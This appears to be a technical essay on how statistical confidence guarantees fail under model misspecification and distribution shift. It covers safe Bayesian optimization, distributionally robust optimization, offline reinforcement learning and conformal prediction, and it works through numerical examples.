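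In offline reinforcement learning, uneven data coverage adds to the problem. Suppose a model predicts value as θ times a single feature. The feature is 0.1 in state X, which supplies 99 percent of the data, and 1 in state Y, which supplies the rest. The true values are 0.06 and 0.49, so θ = 0.5 would put both predictions within 0.01 of the truth. With unlimited data, least squares sets θ to about 0.545 because it mostly fits X, and it overestimates Y by 0.055. The value of a policy that always leads to Y is overestimated by the same amount. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this misspecification amplification and proposes a regression method based on robust optimization that avoids it.

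Errors also build up over time. In sequential problems with discount factor γ, Lattimore and colleagues' guarantee allows an error of order ε√d/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.001, d = 100 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 100, the largest discounted total that rewards between 0 and 1 can reach.

A model class can contain the true value function and still be inadequate. Jiang and Xie explain that fitted-Q, a common method, runs a series of regressions, each of which uses the previous estimate to construct its targets. The usual guarantee therefore requires Bellman completeness, meaning that the class must also contain the exact target for every function in it. Enlarging the class may not fix this, because each added function has a target that the class must also contain.

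### The smoothness constant in a Gaussian process

Engineers often have to improve a machine's settings without ever trying a dangerous one. SafeOpt, a standard algorithm for this, models performance as a Gaussian process, which gives every setting x an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). It uses the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) to work out which settings stay above a safety threshold, and tries only those.

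Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examine where β comes from. The bound most often used in proofs is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R measures the noise and γ, here, how informative the observations so far could have been. B is the norm of the unknown function in the space of functions that the model's kernel generates. It is larger for functions that vary more, or more abruptly.

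The failure probability δ appears only in the second term, so it cannot compensate for a wrong B. If R is 0.1 and the user sets B to 2 when the true norm is 10, making up the difference would take a δ below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The derived β is often too cautious to be useful, so published implementations have set it to 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula gives a β above 10. They drew 10,000 data sets per function, and on average the true function left the bounds in 2,727 of them. This number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. A likely reason is that the data covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the bounds. Far from the data, whether a bound fails depends almost entirely on the function.

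SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one such function. Tuning β by trial and error is not an acceptable remedy here, because each error is the kind of accident SafeOpt is meant to prevent.

Fiedler and colleagues recommend a sharper formula that replaces γ with a quantity computed from the data. It often gives bounds not much wider than the heuristic ones, but it still needs B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to derive B from what engineers typically know. The kernel can also be wrong, since even a kernel from the right family can produce a space that does not contain the true function if its length scale is wrong.

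One response is to estimate B from the data. This is difficult because safety requires an overestimate, and the fitted function tends to have a smaller norm than the true one. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) gives an overestimate and proves a safety guarantee for the algorithm using it. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm, but still assumes the true function lies in the kernel's space.

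Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety on a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which performance can change. If a tested setting scores at least 0.7 and the score changes by at most 2 per unit, every setting within 0.1 units scores at least 0.5. Engineers can interpret this constant more easily than a norm, but they must know it before starting, because estimating it would take trials that would already have to be safe.

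### Certainty about the closest wrong model

If the prior excludes the truth, a Bayesian posterior can concentrate on a false model. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, it concentrates on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy. Suppose an analyst believes that an option succeeds either 30 or 60 percent of the time, but the true rate is 50 percent. After 1,000 trials, the posterior will almost certainly put nearly all its probability on the 60 percent rate. Its 5 percent quantile is then 60 percent, which is 10 percentage points too high, and more trials will not lower it.

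How much a wrong model matters depends on the decision. Suppose 99 percent of losses are about 0.5 and the rest are about 50, so the average is about 1. An analyst who fits an exponential distribution, which has only one parameter, will estimate the average correctly. But the fitted distribution gives losses above 40 a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, when the true probability is 1 percent. This error is harmless to someone who cares only about the average loss, but it could ruin someone insuring against large losses.

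### When the ambiguity set has the wrong center

A ball around the recorded frequencies converges to the true distribution as independent records accumulate, but a ball around a fitted model may not. Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, point out that the standard way to convert a divergence radius into a confidence level assumes that the true distribution belongs to the same parametric family as the center. If it does not, the confidence level can be meaningless.

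If the central model has two fitted parameters, as a normal distribution does, the 95 percent radius is about 3/n. If the true distribution has a divergence of 0.02 from the closest normal distribution, the radius is too small to include the true distribution once n exceeds about 150. Ma and colleagues suggest interpreting the radius through business risks instead. In their example, a radius of 0.01 has the same effect as requiring at most a 2 percent chance of a return below −13 percent. This requirement is easier to understand, but the 2 percent still comes from the central model.

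Refitting the model on more data does not remove the problem. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that a refitted model approaches the limit its family allows, which may be some distance Δ from the truth. Any Wasserstein ball around that limit must have a radius of at least Δ to contain the truth. Suppose a model assumes a standard deviation of 10 everywhere, but the true value in one situation is 15. If both distributions are normal with the same mean, the Wasserstein distance between them is 4.0, so the radius must be at least 4.0 to contain the truth. The resulting loss may be smaller than this minimum radius, depending on the decision.

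### Correcting the set with held-out forecasts

Zhou and colleagues' method, diagnostic-transport DRO, keeps the original model and learns its errors from held-out cases. For each case, it finds the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method estimates their actual distribution, G, for the situation at hand, and uses G to move each outcome y to

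T(y) = the outcome at forecast level G⁻¹(forecast level of y).

Suppose a model forecasts demand as uniform between 0 and 100, but held-out demand tends to be higher, with G(u) = u². The forecast median, at level 0.50, is 50. Since G⁻¹(0.50) is 0.71, the method moves the median to 71, which is correct if G is correct.

The method applies the same map to every distribution in the ball, which changes the ball's shape as well as its center. It measures distances on the original scale, where a corrected demand y sits at y²/100. Moving demand from 10 to 20 therefore uses 3 units of the radius, and moving it from 90 to 100 uses 19, whereas each move would use 10 in an ordinary ball. The reshaped ball allows less movement among high demands, the ones a retailer worried about shortages would otherwise plan for.

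Zhou and colleagues isolate the effect of the set's shape with a constructed example in which each unit bought costs 1 and each unit short costs 20. The ordinary ball and the reshaped one have the same center, a demand of 0.8 out of a possible 1, and the same radius, 0.015. The buyer purchases the maximum of 1 with the ordinary ball and 0.9 with the reshaped one, and the certificates are 1 and 0.96 respectively.

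To contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, the radius can be

range of outcomes × [r + √(ln(4/δ)/(2m))],

where r bounds the error in G with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and m is the number of simulated scenarios. The user can make the second term small with more computation. The first shrinks as held-out cases accumulate, so there is no longer a floor. The theorem requires a single numerical outcome with a known range, and held-out cases that are independent of one another and of the training data.

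To find r, one of the paper's constructions estimates G from the cases within a distance h of the current situation, which requires a known limit on how fast G changes between situations. If G changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, h is 0.05 and 500 cases fall within that distance, r is about 0.117 at δ = 0.05. With 10,000 scenarios and outcomes between 0 and 100, the radius is about 13. If the limit is unknown, Zhou and colleagues suggest a bootstrap estimate with an extra allowance for bias, measured by how much the fit changes when h is halved. They describe this as a practical proxy without a general guarantee.

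In all four simulated problems used to test the method, the starting model was linear, with normal errors and a constant spread. In the first problem, the average outcome shifted after training, and refitting eventually did about as well as the new method. In one of the other three, the true spread increased near the situation of interest. In another, the distribution was skewed, and in the last, there was an 8 percent chance of a very high outcome. Refitting could not correct the model's errors in these three problems, and the new method had lower regret. The advantage of reshaping the ball over only moving its center was largest in the problem with rare high outcomes.

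The other test involved planning repair resources each month from 2017 to August 2024, using outage records from an electric utility in Indianapolis. The original model used data from 2014 to 2016. A standard robust method based on that model became more and more conservative. Monthly refitting helped, but its results still varied as conditions changed. The diagnostic methods had lower and steadier regret for most of the period, including for severe outages. One of them used the corrected forecast without an ambiguity set, and the full method generally did at least as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from correcting the forecast.

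The outage test does not confirm the theorem, because some records from 2016 were used for both training and calibration and the outages were clustered by substation. The results also come from a weighted sample of 6,624 outages at six substations, out of 62,890 usable records. In both tests, Zhou and colleagues tuned the radius so that certificates would cover observed average losses about 90 percent of the time. They note that this is not the same as the ambiguity set containing the true distribution.

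### What conformal prediction escapes

Under exchangeability, conformal sets keep their average coverage even if the forecasts are biased, because the errors in the calibration sample include the bias. But a wrong model can make the sets larger than necessary and their coverage uneven. Suppose forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the cases and 3 for the other half, but the model uses a single standard deviation for all of them. A 90 percent conformal interval then extends about 3.85 on each side of every forecast. It covers nearly 100 percent of the cases with the smaller standard deviation and only about 80 percent of the others. With the correct standard deviation for each group, the intervals would extend 1.64 and 4.93 on each side, cover 90 percent of each group and be 15 percent shorter on average.

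Conformal prediction also cannot correct the clinic's bias. Patients who never returned are missing from the calibration sample too, so the 90 percent guarantee applies only to patients who return.

### Allowing for bias and checking for it

The most direct remedy is to subtract a fixed allowance for bias as well as the sampling penalty. An allowance of 0.05 would restore the clinic's 95 percent coverage at every sample size. In the running example, option B's lower bound is 0.584 and option A's is 0.557. If B's records might overstate its success rate by 0.03 more than A's do, the extra allowance lowers B's bound to 0.554 and the rule selects A.

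The user must know a bound on the bias in advance, and in a regression the allowance for bias must include the amplification. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) notes that widening the confidence intervals this way repairs linear UCB only if the misspecification level is known. Even then, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the wider intervals account for the model's error without reducing it.

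Held-out checks need less prior knowledge, but they require outcomes free of the suspected bias. The clinic could get such outcomes by tracing a random sample of 400 patients, whether or not they returned. The resulting unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 0.025, would be more useful for a lower bound than 10,000 biased records. Small checks are also easy to pass by luck. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a radius passed if its certificate covered at least 45 of 50 batches of outcomes. A certificate with a true coverage of 85 percent would pass this check about 22 percent of the time.

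### Decision theory for models that may all be wrong

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent treat a model as an approximation and plan for the worst alternative near it. They decide how near using detection-error probabilities. They imagine a statistician who must tell the model from the worst alternative using a sample of the available size, and they average the chances of the two possible mistakes. A probability of 0.50 means the data cannot distinguish the two models. The user picks a value, often between 0.10 and 0.20, and adjusts the size of the set of alternatives to match.

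For the mean of normal data with a known standard deviation, a detection-error probability of 0.20 corresponds to an alternative 1.68 standard errors from the model, and 0.10 corresponds to one 2.56 standard errors away. The first distance is almost the same as that of the usual 95 percent lower bound from the estimate. Because standard errors shrink as data accumulate, the allowance shrinks too, on the reasoning that someone would have noticed a larger error. Shrinking the allowance makes sense for errors the data can reveal, provided someone looks for them, but it leaves no lasting protection against a bias like the clinic's, which no number of records would reveal.

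Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci, in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), separate doubt about which model is right from doubt about whether any is. The decision maker starts with a set of models and values each action at the lowest result, over all distributions, of

expected utility + λ × relative entropy from the nearest model in the set.

As λ grows, this approaches the max-min rule over the original set. A smaller λ expresses more fear that every model is wrong.

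Suppose the set allows B's success rate to be anything from 0.584 up, and a success is worth 1. The max-min value is 0.584. It falls to 0.572 when λ is 10 and to 0.461 when λ is 1, so someone with a safe default worth 0.50 would adopt B at λ = 10 and keep the default at λ = 1. More trials can narrow the set of models, but they do not remove this extra discount. The user has to choose λ, and sampling theory does not supply a value for it.

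## Can a confidence level protect against conditions that differ from the data?

A discount that does not shrink with more trials is also the natural way to allow for a change in conditions, since we can't learn from old records how far next year will differ from last year. Confidence levels deal with poor data coverage in an environment that stays the same. If a hospital's records include few patients on a high dose, the interval for that dose is wide, and an LCB penalty steers the policy away from it. Offline reinforcement learning papers such as *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) also call this poor coverage "distribution shift".

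If a new strain of the disease made every dose less effective, the intervals would not change, because they measure only how much the old results varied. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) deliberately studies limited data without a change in conditions. It compares learning algorithms in several simulators fitted to the same offline data, then uses the chosen algorithm in the environment that produced those data. Averaging over the simulators improves the choice, but the simulators differ only because the data are limited.

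### An allowance that does not shrink

If the total variation distance between the old and new processes is at most τ, the average of a reward between 0 and 1 can fall by at most τ. A lower bound for the new conditions is therefore

average − w − τ,

where w is the usual sampling width. Suppose option B in the running example kept its average of 0.72 as its record grew, and the user allows for a change of τ = 0.10.

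| Trials of B | Sampling width | Allowance for change | Lower bound under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.10 | 0.484 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.10 | 0.577 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.606 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.619 |

A Wasserstein radius set using sampling theory covers only the second column. Kuhn and colleagues interpret the radius as the largest estimation error the user wants to protect against.

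Leaving out the third column can make additional data harmful. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) tests a learner that starts with offline data and then continues in a different environment. When the offline sample was small, enlarging it increased the regret of a method that did not account for the difference, because the method relied more on the old data and became more confident in a wrong model. With still more offline data, the regret fell again. The two environments differed only slightly in this experiment, so the method lost little by exploring less.

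### Two layers of pessimism

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build both allowances into one algorithm. It first fits a model of the old environment and forms a confidence set of models that predict the recorded transitions about as well. Around each model P in that set, it then places a second set, Φ(P), of environments that the policy might meet in use. The value of a policy is

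the minimum over P in the confidence set of the minimum over environments in Φ(P) of the policy's expected return,

and the algorithm picks the policy with the highest value. In the bandit example, the outer minimum subtracts the sampling width and the inner one subtracts 0.10, which gives the last column of the table.

Regret here compares worst cases. It is the best policy's lowest return over Φ(P*), where P* is the true old environment, minus the learned policy's lowest return over the same set. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

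regret ≤ √C × the sum over steps of √Err.

Err measures the error in the worst-case values that models in the confidence set predict at a given step. In the problems studied, it shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. C measures data coverage by comparing how often the best robust policy would visit each state-action pair, in any environment in Φ(P*), with how often that pair appears in the data.

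The failure probability δ affects only the confidence set. The user must choose the distance and radius that define Φ, and the theorem takes both as given. If the real environment lies outside Φ(P*), the theorem gives no guarantee about the policy's return there. Newer work also requires the user to specify the set. *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers two-player games, allows a separate set for each player but still treats both radii as prescribed.

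The coverage condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, and it never broke down in the records. A total variation radius of 0.05 allows an environment in which it breaks down for good with probability 0.05 after every step. The records contain no broken machine, so C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. A relative entropy ball avoids this by ruling out transitions that the old environment never makes, but it offers no protection against breakdowns.

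Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. For a problem with 5 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and C = 4, the regret bound from 10,000 trajectories at δ = 0.05 is about 220 if the unspecified constant is 1, while the largest possible return is 20.

### How much coverage can a change remove?

Conformal prediction has a simpler answer to the same question. If two distributions are at total variation distance τ, we can draw cases from them in pairs, one from each, so that the two members of a pair are identical with probability 1 − τ. The set for the new case can miss only if the set for its old partner would have missed, which has probability at most δ, or if the two cases differ, which has probability τ. Therefore

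coverage under the new conditions ≥ 1 − δ − τ.

A 90 percent set may thus cover only 75 percent of cases at τ = 0.15. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to training language models, uses this proof.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give a more general bound in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that allows each past case to have its own distribution. For independent cases, the loss of coverage is at most about twice the past cases' average distance from the new case. If all past cases are at distance 0.15, a slightly sharper version guarantees about 62 percent coverage. The pairing argument gives a stronger guarantee here because it uses the fact that the calibration cases share one distribution.

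Without further assumptions, 75 percent is the best possible guarantee. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, calculate the exact worst case over a ball with two parameters. Every score may move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of the cases may then change arbitrarily. If F(q) is the share of old scores at or below the threshold q, the lowest coverage in the ball is

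F(q − ε) − ρ.

To keep coverage at 1 − δ throughout the ball, the user takes the 1 − δ + ρ quantile of the old scores and adds ε. The table shows the result for a 90 percent interval when forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of cases that may change arbitrarily, ρ | Quantile level | Half-width, ε = 0 | Half-width, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.64 | 2.14 |
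| 0.05 | 95% | 1.96 | 2.46 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 2.58 | 3.08 |
| 0.099 | 99.9% | 3.29 | 3.79 |
| 0.10 or more | none | unlimited | unlimited |

When ρ is small, a fairly small increase in the size of the set is enough for protection. Once ρ reaches δ, the arbitrary cases alone can use up all the allowed misses, so only a set that contains every outcome is safe. For a 99 percent guarantee, this happens at ρ = 0.01. A higher coverage level therefore leaves less room for conditions to change.

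Aolaritei and colleagues report that their method kept its coverage with reasonably small prediction sets on three image collections. One of these, iWildCam, contains wildlife-camera photographs with real differences between training and test conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same threshold to safe planning in changed environments.

### When the form of the change is known

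These worst cases assume nothing about which cases change. Much better guarantees are available under covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Suppose 80 percent of a clinic's calibration patients are under 65, and its threshold covers 95 percent of these younger patients but only 70 percent of older ones. Overall coverage is 90 percent. In a second clinic, where half of the patients are older, coverage falls to 82.5 percent. The total variation distance between the two clinics is 0.30, so the general bound guarantees only 60 percent.

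Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction for this problem in 2019. Each calibration score gets a weight equal to the probability of the patient's features in the new population divided by their probability in the old one. Younger patients here have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is the lowest score such that patients with scores at or below it account for at least 90 percent of the total weight. That total includes the new patient's weight, with the new patient's score treated as infinite. This restores average coverage of at least 90 percent if the weights are right.

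Unequal weights make the threshold noisier. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, asks how far the coverage of one particular threshold can fall below the target. In his example, a subgroup makes up 0.05 percent of the calibration population but 1 percent of the new one, so its members have a weight of about 21. Under a bound based on the largest weight, 10,000 calibration cases count as about 480. Pournaderi's bound uses the average weight over the 5 percent of the new population with the highest weights. That average is 5.2, so the same cases count as about 1,900.

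Certifying a single threshold can still take a lot of data. If the largest weight is 4 and the user wants 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, one of Pournaderi's bounds requires at least 1,100 calibration cases and a cruder one requires 9,600. With fewer cases than a bound requires, its safety margin uses up the entire 5 percent allowance for misses, so the prediction set has to include every possible outcome.

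The weights are also rarely known. The user can estimate them from the new patients' features, without waiting for outcomes, but errors in the weights reduce coverage. Pournaderi cites a bound by Lei and Candès under which coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error, so weights that are wrong by 0.2 on average could lower coverage by as much as 10 percentage points. More seriously, features alone cannot show whether the relation between features and outcomes has changed. If a new strain causes severe illness in patients whose test results look normal, the weights all equal 1 and the method makes no correction.

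*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows that relation to change as well. The user lists a class of functions of both features and outcomes, and the method aims for the target coverage under every shift whose probability ratio belongs to the class. The user doesn't need to know a single ratio in advance, but has to decide which kinds of change to include.

### Gradual drift and repeated feedback

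When conditions drift, recent cases are usually closer to the next one. Barber and colleagues set the threshold from weighted scores, giving each case a fixed weight such as 0.99 raised to the power of its age. The bound on lost coverage then uses the weighted average of the past cases' total variation distances from the next case. Suppose there are 500 past cases, and this distance grows by 0.001 with each step of age.

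| Weight retained per step of age | Largest possible loss of coverage | Share of total weight on the new case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 50 points | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 19 points | 1% |
| 0.95 | 4 points | 5% |

Faster decay of the weights reduces the possible loss of coverage but makes the threshold depend on fewer cases. The method treats the new case's unknown score as infinite, so at a decay factor of 0.90, where that case has 10 percent of the weight, a 90 percent interval becomes unlimited. Barber and colleagues leave the best choice of weights open. They note that rough knowledge of the drift may be enough to choose them, and that fixed weights do not reduce coverage if the cases turn out to be exchangeable.

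In a test on real records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90 percent target for a substantial part of the period, while the weighted intervals stayed close to it. Nobody could have told from the bound whether coverage would be too low or too high. If outcomes become more variable over time, intervals based on past errors are too narrow and coverage falls, but if outcomes become steadier, the same method produces intervals that cover too much.

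Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, reacts to misses instead of predicting the drift. It is one of several methods that, as Hullman and colleagues note, borrow from online learning. After each outcome, the user changes the working failure probability:

next level = current level + γ × (δ − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last set missed and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level, which enlarges the next set. If the level falls to zero or below, the set contains every outcome and cannot miss, and if it rises to 1 or above, the set is empty and must miss. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

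Adding up the changes over T rounds gives the long-run guarantee. The total change in the level is γ times the sum of (δ − miss), and it cannot exceed the length of the permitted range. If the level starts at δ, and δ is at most 1/2, the share of misses is therefore within

(1 − δ + γ) / (γT)

of δ. With δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, this is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. With γ = 0.005 it is 18 points, so slow adjustment gives a weak guarantee over the same period.

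This argument assumes nothing about the data, but its result concerns only the average over time. A method could satisfy it by listing every outcome in nine cases out of ten and none in the tenth. The user also has to learn each outcome soon after the decision, which a hospital studying five-year survival cannot do. The method also adjusts only after misses have done harm. If a sudden change makes every ordinary set miss, the method with γ = 0.005 can miss 23 times in a row before its set contains everything, compared with 3 times for γ = 0.05.

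### Where could a shift radius come from?

A user who has to decide before seeing new outcomes still needs a number for the possible change, and past changes are one source. Suppose a clinic has 20 years of data and computes how much a treatment's success rate changed from each year to the next. If next year's change is exchangeable with the 19 past ones, the chance of a fall larger than any of them is at most 1/20. The largest past fall is therefore a 95 percent bound on next year's fall, by the same ranking argument that supports conformal prediction.

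The sample size in this calculation is the number of changes, not the number of patients. With a success rate near 0.70, treating 10,000 patients a year instead of 100 lowers the standard error of each measured change from about 0.065 to 0.0065, but there are still only 19 changes. A 99 percent bound would require 99 changes. The same reasoning applies to differences between hospitals. Data from 19 hospitals can support a 95 percent bound for a twentieth hospital only if it resembles the others as much as they resemble one another. That assumption would fail for a hospital that volunteers for a study because its patients are unusual. The corresponding assumption about yearly changes would fail in the first year of a pandemic.

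Measuring the distance between whole distributions is much harder. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation distance without knowing the two densities, and develops other ways to bound the loss of coverage. With continuous measurements, two samples usually have no values in common, so the total variation distance between their observed frequencies is 1 even if nothing has changed. Measuring changes in the quantity that matters for the decision, such as the success rate or the forecast errors, is easier. Barber and colleagues' bound likewise depends only on the distance between forecast errors, which can be small even when irrelevant features have changed a lot.

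In a sensitivity analysis, the user calculates how large a change in conditions would alter the decision, then judges whether a change that large is plausible. This doesn't require estimating the actual change. Option B has a lower bound of 0.584, so it remains better than a default worth 0.50 as long as B's success rate falls by less than 0.084. If the change affects only B, its bound stays above A's bound of 0.557 as long as the fall is less than 0.027. A doctor can discuss whether a treatment might lose three percentage points of effectiveness, but the answer is still a judgment and has no failure probability.

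Experts can also state a bound directly if it is in units they understand. Few people could say whether next year's patients will be within a total variation distance of 0.10 of this year's. Aolaritei and colleagues use two parameters that are easier to discuss. For example, an engineer may know that a sensor drifts by at most half a degree, and may be willing to assume that at most 2 percent of readings come from unknown faults.

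Corruption models use similar quantities for errors in the records. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, allow an adversary to replace a fraction ε of the records with anything and to move the others by an average of ρ. If the uncorrupted data have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, the error in estimating their distribution along any k directions is of the order of

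√(kε) + ρ + a sampling term.

The sampling term vanishes as the number of records grows, but the first two terms remain, and no method can improve on their order in large samples. With k = 1, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, they add up to 0.15, ignoring constants. Because of the square root, even rare corruption has a large effect. Replacing 1 percent of the records contributes 0.1 here, twice as much as moving all the others by 0.05.

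Nietert and colleagues use such an error bound as the radius of a Wasserstein ball. If the loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, the extra loss of the resulting decision is at most of the order of that bound times the slope of the best loss function, even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. An audit could give a rough estimate of ε. If a clinic checks 400 random records against the original files and finds 8 wrong, ε is about 0.02. But this estimate covers only errors in past records, so the clinic still needs another way to set the allowance for future changes.

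### Is a large radius a cheap safeguard?

*Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (2026) argues that when conditions differ greatly, choosing a large radius is not a safe substitute for estimating it, because a set large enough to contain the new environment also contains many worse ones, and planning for those reduces performance in the environment that arises.

The loss grows with the number of steps. Over 20 steps, the machine that never broke down has a return of 20. Allowing a breakdown probability of 0.05 after every step lowers its worst-case return to 12.8, and allowing 0.10 lowers it to 8.8. Another machine can't break down but earns only 0.5 per step, for a total of 10. A manager who follows the max-min rule would switch to it if the radius is 0.10 but not if it is 0.05. If breakdowns remain as rare as before, the switch halves the return.

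In a one-step choice, subtracting the same allowance from A and B leaves B ranked first, but it can lead the user to reject both in favor of a default. Comparing them with the default this way is fair only if the default would keep its value when conditions change. If a new strain of the disease weakens every treatment, the existing treatment needs an allowance too. Subtracting one only from the new treatments would favor the status quo without a statistical basis.

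A large ball can also have the wrong shape. Suppose a forecast's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a change adds 0.5 to every error. The coverage of a 90 percent interval then falls to 86 percent. The total variation distance is 0.20, so the general bound guarantees only 70 percent. A bound that assumes each score moves by at most 0.5 guarantees 75 percent. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a bound based on movement in the scores, using how far the features can move and how quickly the score can change in response. Such a bound can be useful when every case moves a little, even if the total variation distance is close to 1.

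A large change in a few cases can raise the average loss while barely reducing coverage. Suppose 1 percent of a retailer's daily demands rise by 100 units. The total variation distance is only 0.01, so a conformal set for demand loses at most 1 percentage point of coverage. But average demand rises by 1 unit, and if each missed sale costs $3, the average daily loss can rise by $3. A radius chosen to protect coverage would give the user little idea of this loss. A Wasserstein ball of radius 1 includes the change, but it also includes a rise of 1 unit in every day's demand, which requires a different response.

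*Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* proposes moving the center of the set instead of enlarging it. The method estimates the new environment from a limited sample and places a smaller set around that estimate. Suppose B's success rate has fallen from 0.72 to 0.50 since last year. A ball around the old rate needs a radius of at least 0.22 to contain the new one, and the user would have to choose that radius without knowing how much the rate had changed. With 400 trials from this year, the user can calculate the radius from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 0.07 around the new average at δ = 0.05.
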